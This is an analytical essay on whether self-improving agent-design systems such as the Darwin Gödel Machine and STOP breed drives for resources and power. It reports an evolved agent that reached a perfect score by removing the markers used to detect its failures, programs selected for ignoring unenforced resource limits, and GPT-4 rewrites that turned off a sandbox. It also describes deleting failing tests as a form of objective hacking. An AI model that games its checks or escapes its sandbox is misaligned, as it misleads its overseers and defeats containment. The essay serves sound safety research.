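# The Darwin Gödel Machine and automated agent design: does evolving agents breed a drive for resources and power?

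## The argument that power drives come from evolution

In automated agent design, software instead of a human programmer writes and revises AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model to carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands or editing files. Since 2024, several groups have built systems that do this by a kind of breeding, in which the system keeps a collection of agents, tests them, picks some to modify, tests the results and repeats. Zhang, Hu and colleagues described the best-known of these systems in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). It starts with one simple programming agent, and that agent and its descendants rewrite their own code.

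This research bears on an older dispute about whether advanced AI would want power. Some of the best-known optimists argue that it would not, because AI, unlike humans, did not evolve.

### The argument and its early holders

In steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Animals, humans among them, seek resources and dominance because natural selection rewarded ancestors that did.
2. People design AI systems. Natural selection does not produce them.
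3. A drive of this sort has to come either from natural selection or from someone who builds it in.
4. So AI systems will lack such drives unless someone builds them in.

The argument depends on the claim that these drives have only two possible sources, though its proponents seldom state it. Without that claim, drives for power could have evolved in animals and still arise in machines some other way. Writers who defend instrumental convergence, the thesis that resources and power are useful for almost any goal, think they would. Systems that breed agents raise a different doubt, about whether selection still plays no part in producing AI.

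The psychologist Steven Pinker gave an early version of this argument in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), an essay for the website Edge. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal itself has to come from elsewhere. In his view, human despots exist because natural selection shaped certain hormone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate, and people who expect robots to depose their masters are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. In *We're told to fear robots* (2018), which Popular Science adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, he writes that human reasoning comes bundled with goals such as "dominating rivals and amassing resources", but that a system "designed rather than evolved" could just as easily think like the shmoos, blobby comic-strip creatures who cook themselves for people to eat. This shows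 that intelligence itself doesn't rule out a mind like a shmoo's, but it doesn't show that designed systems will have one.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador went further in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), published on Scientific American's blog network. They compare intelligence to horns or claws, which can help an animal get its way but do not supply the urge to dominate. They argue that evolution wired goals like survival into even the simplest nervous systems as instincts, and that AI systems had no need to evolve a survival instinct because they "did not pass through the crucible of natural selection". Part of their evidence is that female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight often and only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either,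 though competing males sometimes fight over them. Males and females of a species are presumably about equally clever, so something other than intelligence must explain the difference. This is decent evidence that intelligence and the desire to rule are separate, but much weaker evidence that a desire to rule requires natural selection, since every animal in the comparison evolved.

Other contributors to Edge in 2015 made similar arguments, and some named the conditions under which they would worry. The psychologist Roy Baumeister, in *Machines Think but Don't Want, and Hence Aren't Dangerous* (2015), argued that computers care about nothing because evolution did not make them. He thought a computer would need something like free will to become a threat, which would require it at least to re-program itself in a way that nobody had programmed in advance. The evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel,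 in *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm* (2015), made an exception for machines that have to compete for resources to survive and can also alter their own behaviour, which he thought could become self-interested. S. Abbas Raza, in *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence*, thought that only a long process of reproduction, variation and natural selection could give an AI desires of its own, and that AI would not go through one. A 2022 commentary, *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, sets a stricter condition. It sees no existential threat from computers unless they learn to copy themselves without human help while also getting better at copying, and it does not count self-improvement as replication.

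The argument is still in use. *Instrumental succession*, a paper from August 2026, traces many of the differences between humans and AI to the fact that humans evolved and AI was engineered. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich note that if the optimists are right, anyone who attributes a hunger for power to an AI is guilty of anthropomorphism, or biomorphism, the word they prefer.

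### What evolution requires

Whether AI systems evolve depends on what the word demands. Most people in this debate take their answer from the biologist Richard Lewontin, who reduced Darwin's theory to a logical skeleton in *The Units of Selection* (1970). A population will evolve while three conditions hold:

- **Variation.** Individuals differ in their form, their physiology or their behaviour.
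- **Differential reproduction.** Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates. (Lewontin's own term is differential fitness.)
- **Heredity.** Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

The three conditions don't mention genes or cells, and Lewontin points out that any mechanism of inheritance will do, including cultural inheritance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* collects cases of populations that meet the conditions but don't change, because selection keeps a mixture of types stable, and of others that fail a condition but change anyway. Still, the conditions work well enough as a rough test that opponents share them. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development will satisfy all three as companies copy the designs that compete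 best and drop the rest, and that the survivors will tend to be selfish and power-seeking. Boudry and Friederich reject Hendrycks's conclusion but grant that AI development can meet the minimal definition.

Lewontin's list also doesn't include a struggle over resources. Two strains of bacteria can grow in more broth than either could use, and if one divides faster, its share of the population rises, though it has taken nothing from the other. Lewontin describes an even simpler case, from experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues on RNA molecules that an enzyme copies in a test tube. At first, the original RNA and a mutant both doubled in number every minute. When the experimenters added a chemical that interferes with copying, the original took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant, which resisted the chemical, took 2.0, so the mutant spread. This is fairly strong natural selection, acting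 on molecules that have no desires. Showing that something evolves in Lewontin's sense therefore doesn't show that it will seek power. That depends on which traits the process favours and on whether the evolving thing can behave at all.

A computer search can meet the conditions as easily as RNA does. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain the idea with a puzzle about graphs: join as many pairs of 50 points as possible with lines, without making a triangle or a closed loop of four lines. Their search alters short computer programs that each produce a graph, rather than using the more obvious method of starting with a random graph and repeatedly making small changes that raise its score. Suppose the search has three programs, whose graphs have 90, 110 and 130 lines. It passes the better ones to a language model, which writes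 altered versions. A scoring routine runs each new version, counts the lines in its graph and subtracts points for forbidden shapes. The highest-scoring programs become the parents of the next round.

All three conditions hold here. The programs differ, and the ones that score well leave more descendants. An altered version keeps much of its parent's code, so the offspring of good programs tend to be good. The best answer to this puzzle is the Hoffman–Singleton graph, which has 175 lines. One argument for searching among programs is that such orderly graphs often have shorter descriptions in code than the many mediocre ones. Nobody has reason to fear the winning program, because it just produces a graph and stops.

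### Programs that compute and agents that act

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves agents that do more than produce an answer. In SWE-bench, one of the two sets of test problems that Zhang and colleagues used, each task consists of a repository of code and a written description of what needs to change. For example, a user might report that a project's calendar function crashes on 29 February, and the agent would have to repair it without breaking anything else.

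A foundation model is a large model, such as a language model, that its developer has already trained on a great deal of data. On its own it turns text into more text. Given the bug report, it might suggest a sensible repair, but it cannot open the file without a scaffold, which is the ordinary code around the model, including its prompts, its tools, any memory it has, and the workflow that connects them. The model and scaffold together make up the agent. Zhang and colleagues started with a deliberately small scaffold. Its prompt gives the model the location of the repository, the problem and the way to run the project's tests. It has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The model writes a command that searches for the calendar function, and the scaffold runs it and returns the output. The model then writes an edit, the scaffold applies it, and the loop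 continues. In these experiments the foundation model is frozen, meaning that its weights (the numbers it learned in training) do not change, so any improvement from one generation to the next has to come from the scaffold.

The calendar function is much simpler. It takes a date, returns a result and does not influence what its next version looks like. Evolved code with these properties is a static program. AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that Georgiev and colleagues were explaining with their graph puzzle, produces programs of this kind. A user writes a description of the problem, a simple starting program and usually the scoring code, and language models outside the population write every variant. In the mode users favour for hard problems, the evolved program is itself a search routine, which might get 100 seconds to look for a good graph, but even then it does not write the next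 search routine.

The label "coding agent", which Georgiev and colleagues give AlphaEvolve, can mislead here. It fits the system as a whole, but variation and selection act on the program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) uses nearly the same phrase while describing AlphaEvolve's job as improving a piece of Python code. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates changes to the program being built from changes to the agent that builds it, and places AlphaEvolve's search in the first category.

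The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves agents. A parent agent receives its own code as the repository and an improvement to that code as the problem. It works on this problem as it would on the calendar bug, and the edited copy of its code is its child.

This could matter to the argument from evolution in two ways. First, a program that outputs a graph has almost no behaviour in which a tendency to acquire resources could appear. An agent that runs commands can start processes, copy files and use whatever access its operators have left open, so it could show such a tendency, and selection could spread the tendency if it raised test scores. Second, the agent helps produce its children, so its programming habits affect what they are like, in addition to whatever the scoring favours.

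Agents of this kind also come close to the optimists' own exceptions. They re-program themselves, as Baumeister required, at least in their scaffolds. They arise through reproduction with variation and selection, which Raza did not expect AI to have. They fit Pagel's exception only in part, because they can alter their behaviour but it is less clear whether they compete for resources in order to survive. More recently, Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* (2026) defends the optimists' view by quoting the engineer Eric Drexler's observation that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, and not on "whole systems facing survival pressures". But a search that tests complete agents and keeps some of them looks, at first sight, rather like the case Drexler was excluding.

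Evolution does not necessarily produce a drive for power, since the RNA in the test tube evolved too. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry argues that the outcome depends on what the selection favours and who controls reproduction, as it does with domesticated animals. So the question is whether evolving agents the way these systems do breeds a drive for resources and power. If it does not, a further question is whether AI's lack of an evolutionary past can still be the reason for optimism.

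### What would count as a drive for power

The phrase "drive for power" is too vague to test in an experiment. A more usable notion is an acquisitive disposition, a tendency that persists from one task to the next to gain resources, influence or continued existence beyond what the task requires. Boudry similarly distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures from the narrow, context-dependent targets of software. On this account, evolved creatures' goals hold in every context and come with a sense of self and an impulse toward self-preservation. An acquisitive disposition requires the constancy across contexts but not the sense of self.

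If the project's tests are slow in the calendar bug example, an agent that asks for a second machine to run them on is doing its job, provided its instructions allow this. An agent has an acquisitive disposition if, on this task and on fifty unrelated ones, it reserves machine time it never uses, collects passwords it doesn't need, and leaves copies of itself running after the work is done. Real cases will be less clear, because people can disagree about what a task requires.

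Cheating is different from seeking resources or power. An agent could delete the test that fails on 29 February, so that the project's remaining tests pass while the calendar still crashes. This is called objective hacking, which means scoring well on the measured objective without doing what the objective was meant to measure. It raises the agent's score but doesn't give the agent machine time, influence or a better chance of running longer. An agent can do both, for instance by seizing extra computing time in order to cheat. In that case, it helps to check whether the agent keeps seizing time on tasks where doing so no longer affects its score.

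Being highly capable is also different from being inclined to acquire resources or power. If an agent fixes a fifth of the bugs in a test set and its descendants fix half, the descendants are better programmers. They might also be better at acquiring things if they were inclined to. But Pinker, LeCun and Zador have good reason to treat ability and inclination as separate, and a rising score on a programming benchmark measures only ability.

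## How the Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents

### Replacing proof with test scores

The "Gödel Machine" in the system's name comes from a purely theoretical design. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite would be useful.

A Gödel machine starts with two pieces of software. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other is a proof searcher, which systematically looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it now would be better than leaving the code alone. The designers supply a formula that defines "better". Typically it is the total reward the machine can expect between now and the end of its life, at time $T$:

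$$u(s, Env) = E_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau=\text{now}}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the machine, $Env$ is the state of its environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, and $E_{\mu}$ is an average over the ways the environment might respond. To prove anything about $u$, the proof searcher needs axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, what the designers know about the environment, and the resources used in acting and searching for proofs. Once the searcher finds a suitable proof, the machine runs the new program, which may replace all of the machine's code, including the proof searcher.

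Before a Gödel machine rewrites its code, it must prove that switching now is better than leaving the code alone and continuing to search, which might turn up a larger improvement. Schmidhuber therefore proves that every rewrite is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the initial way of searching. The theorem applies only to the reward formula and doesn't establish that the formula captures what the designers wanted. Schmidhuber also notes that the formula allows for actions that extend the machine's expected life. A Gödel machine has no evolutionary past, but it could still have a reason to keep itself running if a longer life meant more reward, as defenders of instrumental convergence would predict.

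The weak point is the need for proof. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power has to ignore improvements it cannot prove. The practical problem is much worse. Zhang and colleagues give the example of adding a seemingly useful tool, such as one for searching code or running tests. Its effect depends on the task and how the model was trained, and a testing tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another. A proof would need axioms that predict how a language model will react to an unfamiliar tool while working on bugs not known in advance, and no one has such axioms.

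The Darwin Gödel Machine makes a change first and tests it afterwards. This is practical, but it gives up the guarantee that each change is an improvement. Test scores are noisy and measure performance on a benchmark, not everything the designers care about. Many changes also make the agent worse. The system therefore needs a way to recover from bad changes, which is the main purpose of its archive of earlier agents.

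### One iteration

Each iteration produces one new agent. The system first draws a parent from the archive, using a formula that gives high-scoring and rarely used agents a better chance of being chosen.

A separate model, OpenAI's o1 in these experiments, then works out what the parent should change. Zhang and colleagues chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models they could use at the time. They give it the parent's code, the log of a failed attempt, the bug report, the parent's attempted fix, the benchmark's private tests and the results of running them. They ask o1 for one detailed plan to improve the agent's general coding ability, not one tailored to a particular bug or repository. The output includes a feature request, written like the issues programmers file on the code-hosting site GitHub.

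Suppose the parent failed on the 29 February calendar bug because its editing tool could only overwrite whole files, and the model dropped an unrelated function while retyping a long file. o1 could reasonably propose a tool that replaces a short passage and leaves the rest of the file unchanged.

The parent then uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to make the requested change to a copy of its own code. The copy becomes the child, and the parent stays in the archive unchanged.

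Testing the child is expensive, so it happens in stages. On SWE-bench, the child first attempts 10 tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. If it passes, it attempts 50 more. It goes on to another 140, for a total of 200, only if it solves over 40% of the first 60 and ranks among the top two agents in the archive. Polyglot, the other benchmark, uses fewer tasks, and an agent has to solve over 40% of the first 10 before it attempts more.

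The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit a codebase, even if it doesn't beat its parent. The system discards every other child, because an agent that can't edit code can't solve the tasks or produce children. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of new agents met this standard, or about 41 out of 80. The system never removes an agent from the archive, so an old, mediocre agent can become a parent again at any point in the run.

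The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves agents in Lewontin's sense, but the variation is very different from random mutation. Every change is proposed by a model that people have told to improve coding ability, and another model carries it out. A new trait therefore has to arise from an attempt to improve coding before selection on test scores can favour it.

### What stays fixed, and the safeguards

The agents can rewrite their prompts, tools and workflow, but not the model's weights, the rules of the archive or the selection rule. In this respect the system is more limited than Schmidhuber's, which could replace its own proof searcher. Zhang and colleagues say they kept the search procedure fixed because their computing budget was limited and evolving it too might take exponentially more computation. They also note that the procedure is code, so a coding agent could in principle edit it. A later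 system called Hyperagents builds on this idea.

The framework could also be extended to agents that retrain the model by rewriting its training scripts, but Zhang and colleagues left this to future work because of the cost.

The system tests each change without prior human approval. Its safeguards limit what an agent can do and leave a record for people to review. All agents run inside sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them from affecting the host computer, with strict time limits and limited network access. According to the command tool's instructions, the agent has no internet access but can install common software packages from a local mirror. Zhang and colleagues also monitored scores and code changes, and did not use the evolved agents in real software projects. The archive records every agent's line of descent, so a reviewer can trace a suspicious feature to the edit that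 introduced it.

Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents, though in a separate experiment one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect its failures. The absence of harmful behaviour is weak evidence that the agents have no drive to acquire resources or power. A sandboxed agent with a time limit has little to acquire, and reviewing code changes is better for finding suspicious features than for finding tendencies that appear only when there is an opportunity to act on them. Zhang and colleagues don't treat the safeguards as sufficient for stronger systems. They warn that repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment when a benchmark leaves out properties that people care about, and they suggest exploring an unmodifiable component that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it.

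### How the system picks parents

The selection rule gives each agent a weight based on two numbers. The agent's score, $\alpha_i$, is the fraction of test tasks it solved, and $n_i$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. The weight and the resulting chance of selection are:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n_i}, \qquad p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The left-hand fraction is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises with the score. It equals one half at a score of 0.5, and the 10 sets how steeply it rises around that point. The other fraction is a novelty bonus that shrinks as an agent accumulates working children. An agent with a perfect score is excluded from the draw because it has no failures to base improvements on.

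Take an archive of three agents:

| Agent | Score | Working children | Score factor | Novelty bonus | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 35% |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.134 | 48% |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.047 | 1.000 | 0.047 | 17% |

Agent A has the best score but isn't the most likely parent, because its four working children have cut its weight to a fifth of what it would otherwise be. If no agent had children, the chances would be about 61%, 33% and 6%. If the system picks B and B produces another working child, B's weight falls to 0.090 and A then has the highest weight, leaving aside the new child, which enters the draw with its own weight. Because each working child lowers its parent's weight, a strong agent gets several chances to reproduce but can't easily dominate the run.

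Nothing else about an agent enters the formula. It doesn't count how much computing time the agent used or how long ago it was created. An agent can have more offspring if its score goes up, but it gets no direct credit for anything else it might gain. (Whether extra resources could help indirectly, by raising the score, is a separate matter.)

Broken children don't count towards $n_i$ either, so an agent whose edits keep failing retains its novelty bonus, and the system keeps trying it at the same weight. This seems reasonable if the aim is to explore every branch, but the rule doesn't explicitly reward skill at self-modification, and an agent that modifies itself well gains only through the descendants it leaves.

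### Scores after 80 iterations

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that human reviewers had filtered to remove unsolvable tasks, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. OpenHands, a human-designed agent that also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks. It was the strongest open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced. An automated search that began with a very simple scaffold had therefore roughly caught up with the best open-source work by human engineers, though it still trailed the best closed systems.

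Polyglot consists of programming exercises in six languages. Most exercises require the agent to write a solution in a single file. The agents used OpenAI's o3-mini to attempt these exercises but still used Claude to modify their own code. The best score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the small test set and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues also ran ablations, versions with one part removed or changed, to find out which parts of the design mattered. The Polyglot scores here are from the small test set.

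| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive: always modify the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-improvement: the first agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy: always choose the top scorer as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Without the archive, the system barely improved on SWE-bench and didn't improve at all on Polyglot. A bad edit becomes the starting point for every later agent, because the system can't return to an earlier one. The greedy version can return to an earlier agent, but it only builds on whichever agent currently scores highest. In the full SWE-bench run, the best agent's lineage twice included an agent that scored lower than its parent, at iterations 4 and 56. In *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI, which developed the system with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British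 Columbia, describes some weaker ancestors, which simple hill-climbing might have discarded, as instrumental in later breakthroughs.

The version without self-improvement is more relevant to the argument from evolution. In it, the first agent edits all the others, so an evolved agent influences its children only through the code they inherit. This version still reached 39.0%, a gain of 19 points compared with the full system's 30, so most of the progress didn't depend on agents getting better at modifying themselves. The remaining 11 points are some evidence that self-modification helps, as is the share of new agents that could still edit code, which was 51.3% in the full system and 32.5% in this version.

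### Whether the improvements transfer

If an evolved scaffold only exploited quirks of one model or one set of tasks, its advantage should vanish elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues moved their best agents to other models and to the other benchmark:

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Model | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
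| SWE-bench | Polyglot | not changed separately | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | not changed separately | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The SWE-bench agent transfers well. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than it evolved with, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, and on Polyglot it scored close to the agent that had evolved there. But the first agent solved only 19.0% with the newer model, slightly less than with the older one, so the starting scaffold was probably limiting both models. Zhang and colleagues kept that scaffold simple to make improvement easy to see. The 30-point gain therefore reflects both the limited starting point and the quality of the search.

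The Polyglot agent's advantage over the first agent, however, shrinks to a little over one point with either Claude model. These gains seem too small to support Zhang and colleagues' view that the improvements generalise across models. It seems more likely that much of what evolved on Polyglot made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models don't share. Running the unevolved agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of o3-mini raised its score from 14.2% to 32.0%, a slightly larger gain than 80 iterations of evolution achieved with o3-mini.

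Transfer between programming languages went better. An agent that Zhang and colleagues evolved only on Polyglot's Python exercises did about as well in the other languages as an agent evolved on all of them.

### The features that evolved

The best SWE-bench agent is six modifications away from the first one. In order, they did the following:

1. Check that a proposed fix isn't empty and doesn't change only test files, and try again if it fails the check.
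2. Let the agent view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file.
3. Replace the command that overwrites entire files with one that swaps a single passage of text, and refuse the edit if the passage is missing or appears more than once.
4. Summarise the earlier conversation when it grows too long for the model to read.
5. Produce up to three candidate fixes, run the project's existing tests on each, and ask a model to pick the best.
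6. Show the model its previous candidates and their test results before it tries again, and call on the model as judge only when the top candidates tie.

A human engineer might have written any of these. The third shows how much the details matter. Agents 6 and 24 in the archive both came from attempts to make editing more precise. Agent 6 kept the old command, added options to it, and scored 23.3%. Agent 24 replaced the command, scored 40.5%, and became the ancestor of many later agents. Because the archive lets several branches attempt the same idea, the search was not limited to the weaker version.

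The best Polyglot agent evolved in broadly similar ways. It makes up to three attempts at an exercise, runs tests after each, and gives the model a summary of what passed and failed. Its editing tool can also insert text and undo the last change.

These features make the agent more careful with files and more persistent with a problem, and none of them resembles a drive for power. The extra attempts make evolved agents more expensive to run, but the agents use the added computation for the task, so it isn't a sign of a drive to acquire resources.

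### How much the experiments can support

The rise from 20% to 50% is too large to be luck. If the tasks behave like independent trials, a score of 50% on 200 of them has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. Comparisons between individual agents are much less reliable, particularly in the early stages of testing. An agent that would solve 35% of such tasks in the long run has roughly a one in six chance of passing the 40% threshold on a set of 60. Luck must therefore have made some agents more or less likely to be selected as parents.

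The search also chose its winner using the same tasks that supplied the winner's score, which tends to inflate that score. On Polyglot, the best agent fell from 38.0% on the small test set to 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the first agent's score hardly moved. Some of that drop could also be chance, because the small set has only about 50 tasks. The headline SWE-bench score comes from the 200 tasks used during the search, out of 500 in the benchmark.

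Those 200 tasks also come from only three of the 12 software projects in SWE-bench, according to the lists that Zhang and colleagues published. Django, a toolkit for building websites, accounts for 153, including all ten in the opening check. Another 25 come from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and 22 from the astronomy library Astropy. An agent could rank highly in the archive by being good at Django in particular, although the results on Polyglot suggest that this isn't the main explanation.

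O1 saw the private tests when it diagnosed failures, so it could have passed on answers to the coding agents, which never saw those tests while solving tasks. For example, it could have requested a feature that only made sense for one hidden test. Zhang and colleagues raise this possibility, but they read through logs and code changes and found no signs of hard-coded answers or overfitting to particular tests. The six modifications support this finding, since checking for an empty fix or viewing part of a file would help with almost any repository. The SWE-bench agent's score on Polyglot also supports it, because Polyglot's tests played no part in that agent's evolution. Information could still have leaked in a subtler way, because the private tests influenced which improvements o1 proposed.

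The system also relies on the assumption that an agent that scores better on coding tasks is better at modifying itself. This is plausible on SWE-bench, where the same model solves the tasks and modifies the agent, and both involve editing an existing codebase. It is less clear on Polyglot, where the scaffold used o3-mini to solve the small exercises it was scored on, but Claude to rewrite an agent.

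Few experiments were repeated, mostly because of the cost. A full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, and testing a single agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. On Polyglot, testing an agent on the same number of tasks with o3-mini cost about $5. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot, with a mean score of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. That is reassuring about the full system, but it doesn't show how much results vary for the versions without self-improvement or without the archive. The SWE-bench runs of those two versions also cost only about $10,000 each. All the versions got the same number of iterations but not the same amount of computation, so it's hard to say how much of the 11-point gap between the full system and the version without self-improvement would remain on an equal budget. The full system's lead over the version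 without the archive is large enough that it probably would remain.

### SWE-bench in late 2026

These scores are now out of date as a measure of what coding agents can do. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard that runs every model in a comparable setup, lists a top score of 97.0% as of 1 September 2026, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on the benchmark because it no longer distinguishes between them. Most of the listed models, including Claude Opus 5, ran in a scaffold whose only tool executes commands. This scaffold is even simpler than the Darwin Gödel Machine's initial agent, which also had an editing tool.

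On SWE-bench, better models have made most of the search's discoveries unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues had noted that stronger models already allowed simpler scaffolds on coding benchmarks. They expect advanced tools, external memory and parallel workflows to remain essential for harder tasks. This is possible, but a result on SWE-bench can't confirm it or rule it out.

The benchmark also had serious flaws. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported auditing 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently. Of these, 59.4% had material faults in their tests or descriptions. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. Others checked for behaviour that the description didn't specify. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce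 parts of the problems or their published solutions from memory, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

The 200 tasks in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments include four that OpenAI uses to illustrate this memorisation, three from Django and one from Astropy. The models in OpenAI's examples are newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so this doesn't show that the evolved agents benefited from remembered answers. Even if they did, memory alone can hardly explain the rise, because the first agent used the same model as they did and solved only 20% of the tasks.

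OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor benchmark but retracted the recommendation five months later. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that the retraction followed a July 2026 audit, which found that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks were broken.

When a system breeds agents by their scores, tests that pass bad fixes are more worrying than tests that reject good ones. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* describes a study by the evaluation group METR, in which four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects, including Sphinx, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automated tests, after adjusting for how often maintainers reject the original human fixes. Many of the objections were to style or code quality, but a meaningful share were to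 fixes that did not solve the underlying problem. The Darwin Gödel Machine's selection rule would give such a fix full credit and make the agent that wrote it more likely to become a parent.

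## Other systems that design agents automatically

Several other systems design agents automatically, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, but not all of them work by evolution in a strong sense. They differ in what a new version inherits from earlier ones, who writes the changes, and what decides which versions become starting points for later ones. These differences matter for the argument from evolution. A tendency to acquire resources can't build up over generations if nothing carries over from one version to the next, and the agents' own habits can't shape their descendants if an outside program writes every change.

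All the systems below keep the foundation model frozen and change only the scaffold. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as usually faster and easier to reverse than changing the model.

### A fixed meta agent

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) named the field in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* and built Meta Agent Search to demonstrate it. A meta agent is an agent that creates or modifies other agents. In this system it was GPT-4, and the agents it wrote ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5. Hu and colleagues supplied fewer than 100 lines of supporting code, so the meta agent only had to write one function that took in a question and returned an answer. The function could call GPT-3.5 with different prompts and combine the replies.

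The search starts from an archive of hand-designed agents, such as one that makes the model reason step by step. The meta agent reads the archive, describes an idea for a new agent, writes the code, and reviews it twice to check that the design is new. The system tests the new agent on a set of validation questions and gives the meta agent up to five chances to repair code that crashes. It then adds the agent and its score to the archive and starts the next round.

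One of the discovered designs solves puzzles from ARC, a test in which the solver has to work out, from a few pairs of grids, the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The agent produces several candidate solutions and gets feedback on them from model calls that play different roles, including experts who check for simplicity or efficiency and a simulated human reviewer. It then refines the candidates and combines the best. The parts of this design appeared separately, in iterations 3, 5, 11 and 12, before the meta agent combined them. The best discovered agent solved 13.7% of the ARC test puzzles, against 8.0% for the best hand-designed one. On MGSM, a set of maths problems in several languages, the best discovered agent scored 53.4% and the best hand-designed agent 39.0%. On graduate-level science questions, the lead was only three points, which could be due to chance.

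Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, this system never changes the meta agent that designs its agents. An agent that becomes better at maths does not make the meta agent better at designing agents. The system also has no selection rule in the usual sense, because the meta agent sees the whole archive and a high-scoring agent's ideas spread only if the meta agent reuses them. Hu and colleagues suggested that future work could let the meta agent improve itself.

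### Programs that rewrite themselves

An earlier system had already tried something like this on a small scale. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with an "improver", a short program that takes a piece of code and a way to score it, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is also a piece of code, it can work on itself. This requires a score for improvers, and Zelikman and colleagues used the average quality of the solutions an improver produces:

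$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big), \qquad I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$$

Here $D$ is a set of tasks, $s$ is a starting solution to a task, $u$ scores solutions to that task, and $L$ is the language model. In the second equation, the improver from round $t-1$ writes its own replacement, $I_t$.

STOP worked fairly well with GPT-4. Zelikman and colleagues developed an improver on a single problem and then tried it on five others. On 3SAT, a standard logic problem, the original improver scored 21.2% and the rewritten one 75.1%. On a scheduling-like assignment problem, the score rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%. With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, average performance fell over successive rounds. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, STOP has no archive of earlier versions, so it can't return to one after a bad rewrite.

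STOP also produced an early case of selection favouring programs that used extra resources. Zelikman and colleagues limited how many times a program could call the language model and the scoring function. When they didn't strictly enforce the limits, most of the generated programs kept to them at first. But programs that ignored the limits scored better, so the improver picked those. This shows that selecting only for scores can favour overuse of a resource when its limit isn't enforced. It doesn't show a drive to acquire resources, since the extra computation went into the task and nothing suggests that the programs would have taken it where it didn't help.

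In a separate test, GPT-4 wrote 10,000 independent rewrites of the original improver, and 0.42% of them contained code to run programs outside the sandbox. Adding a warning didn't lower the rate. Each was a single rewrite of the same starting program, so the behaviour came from the model and not from generations of selection.

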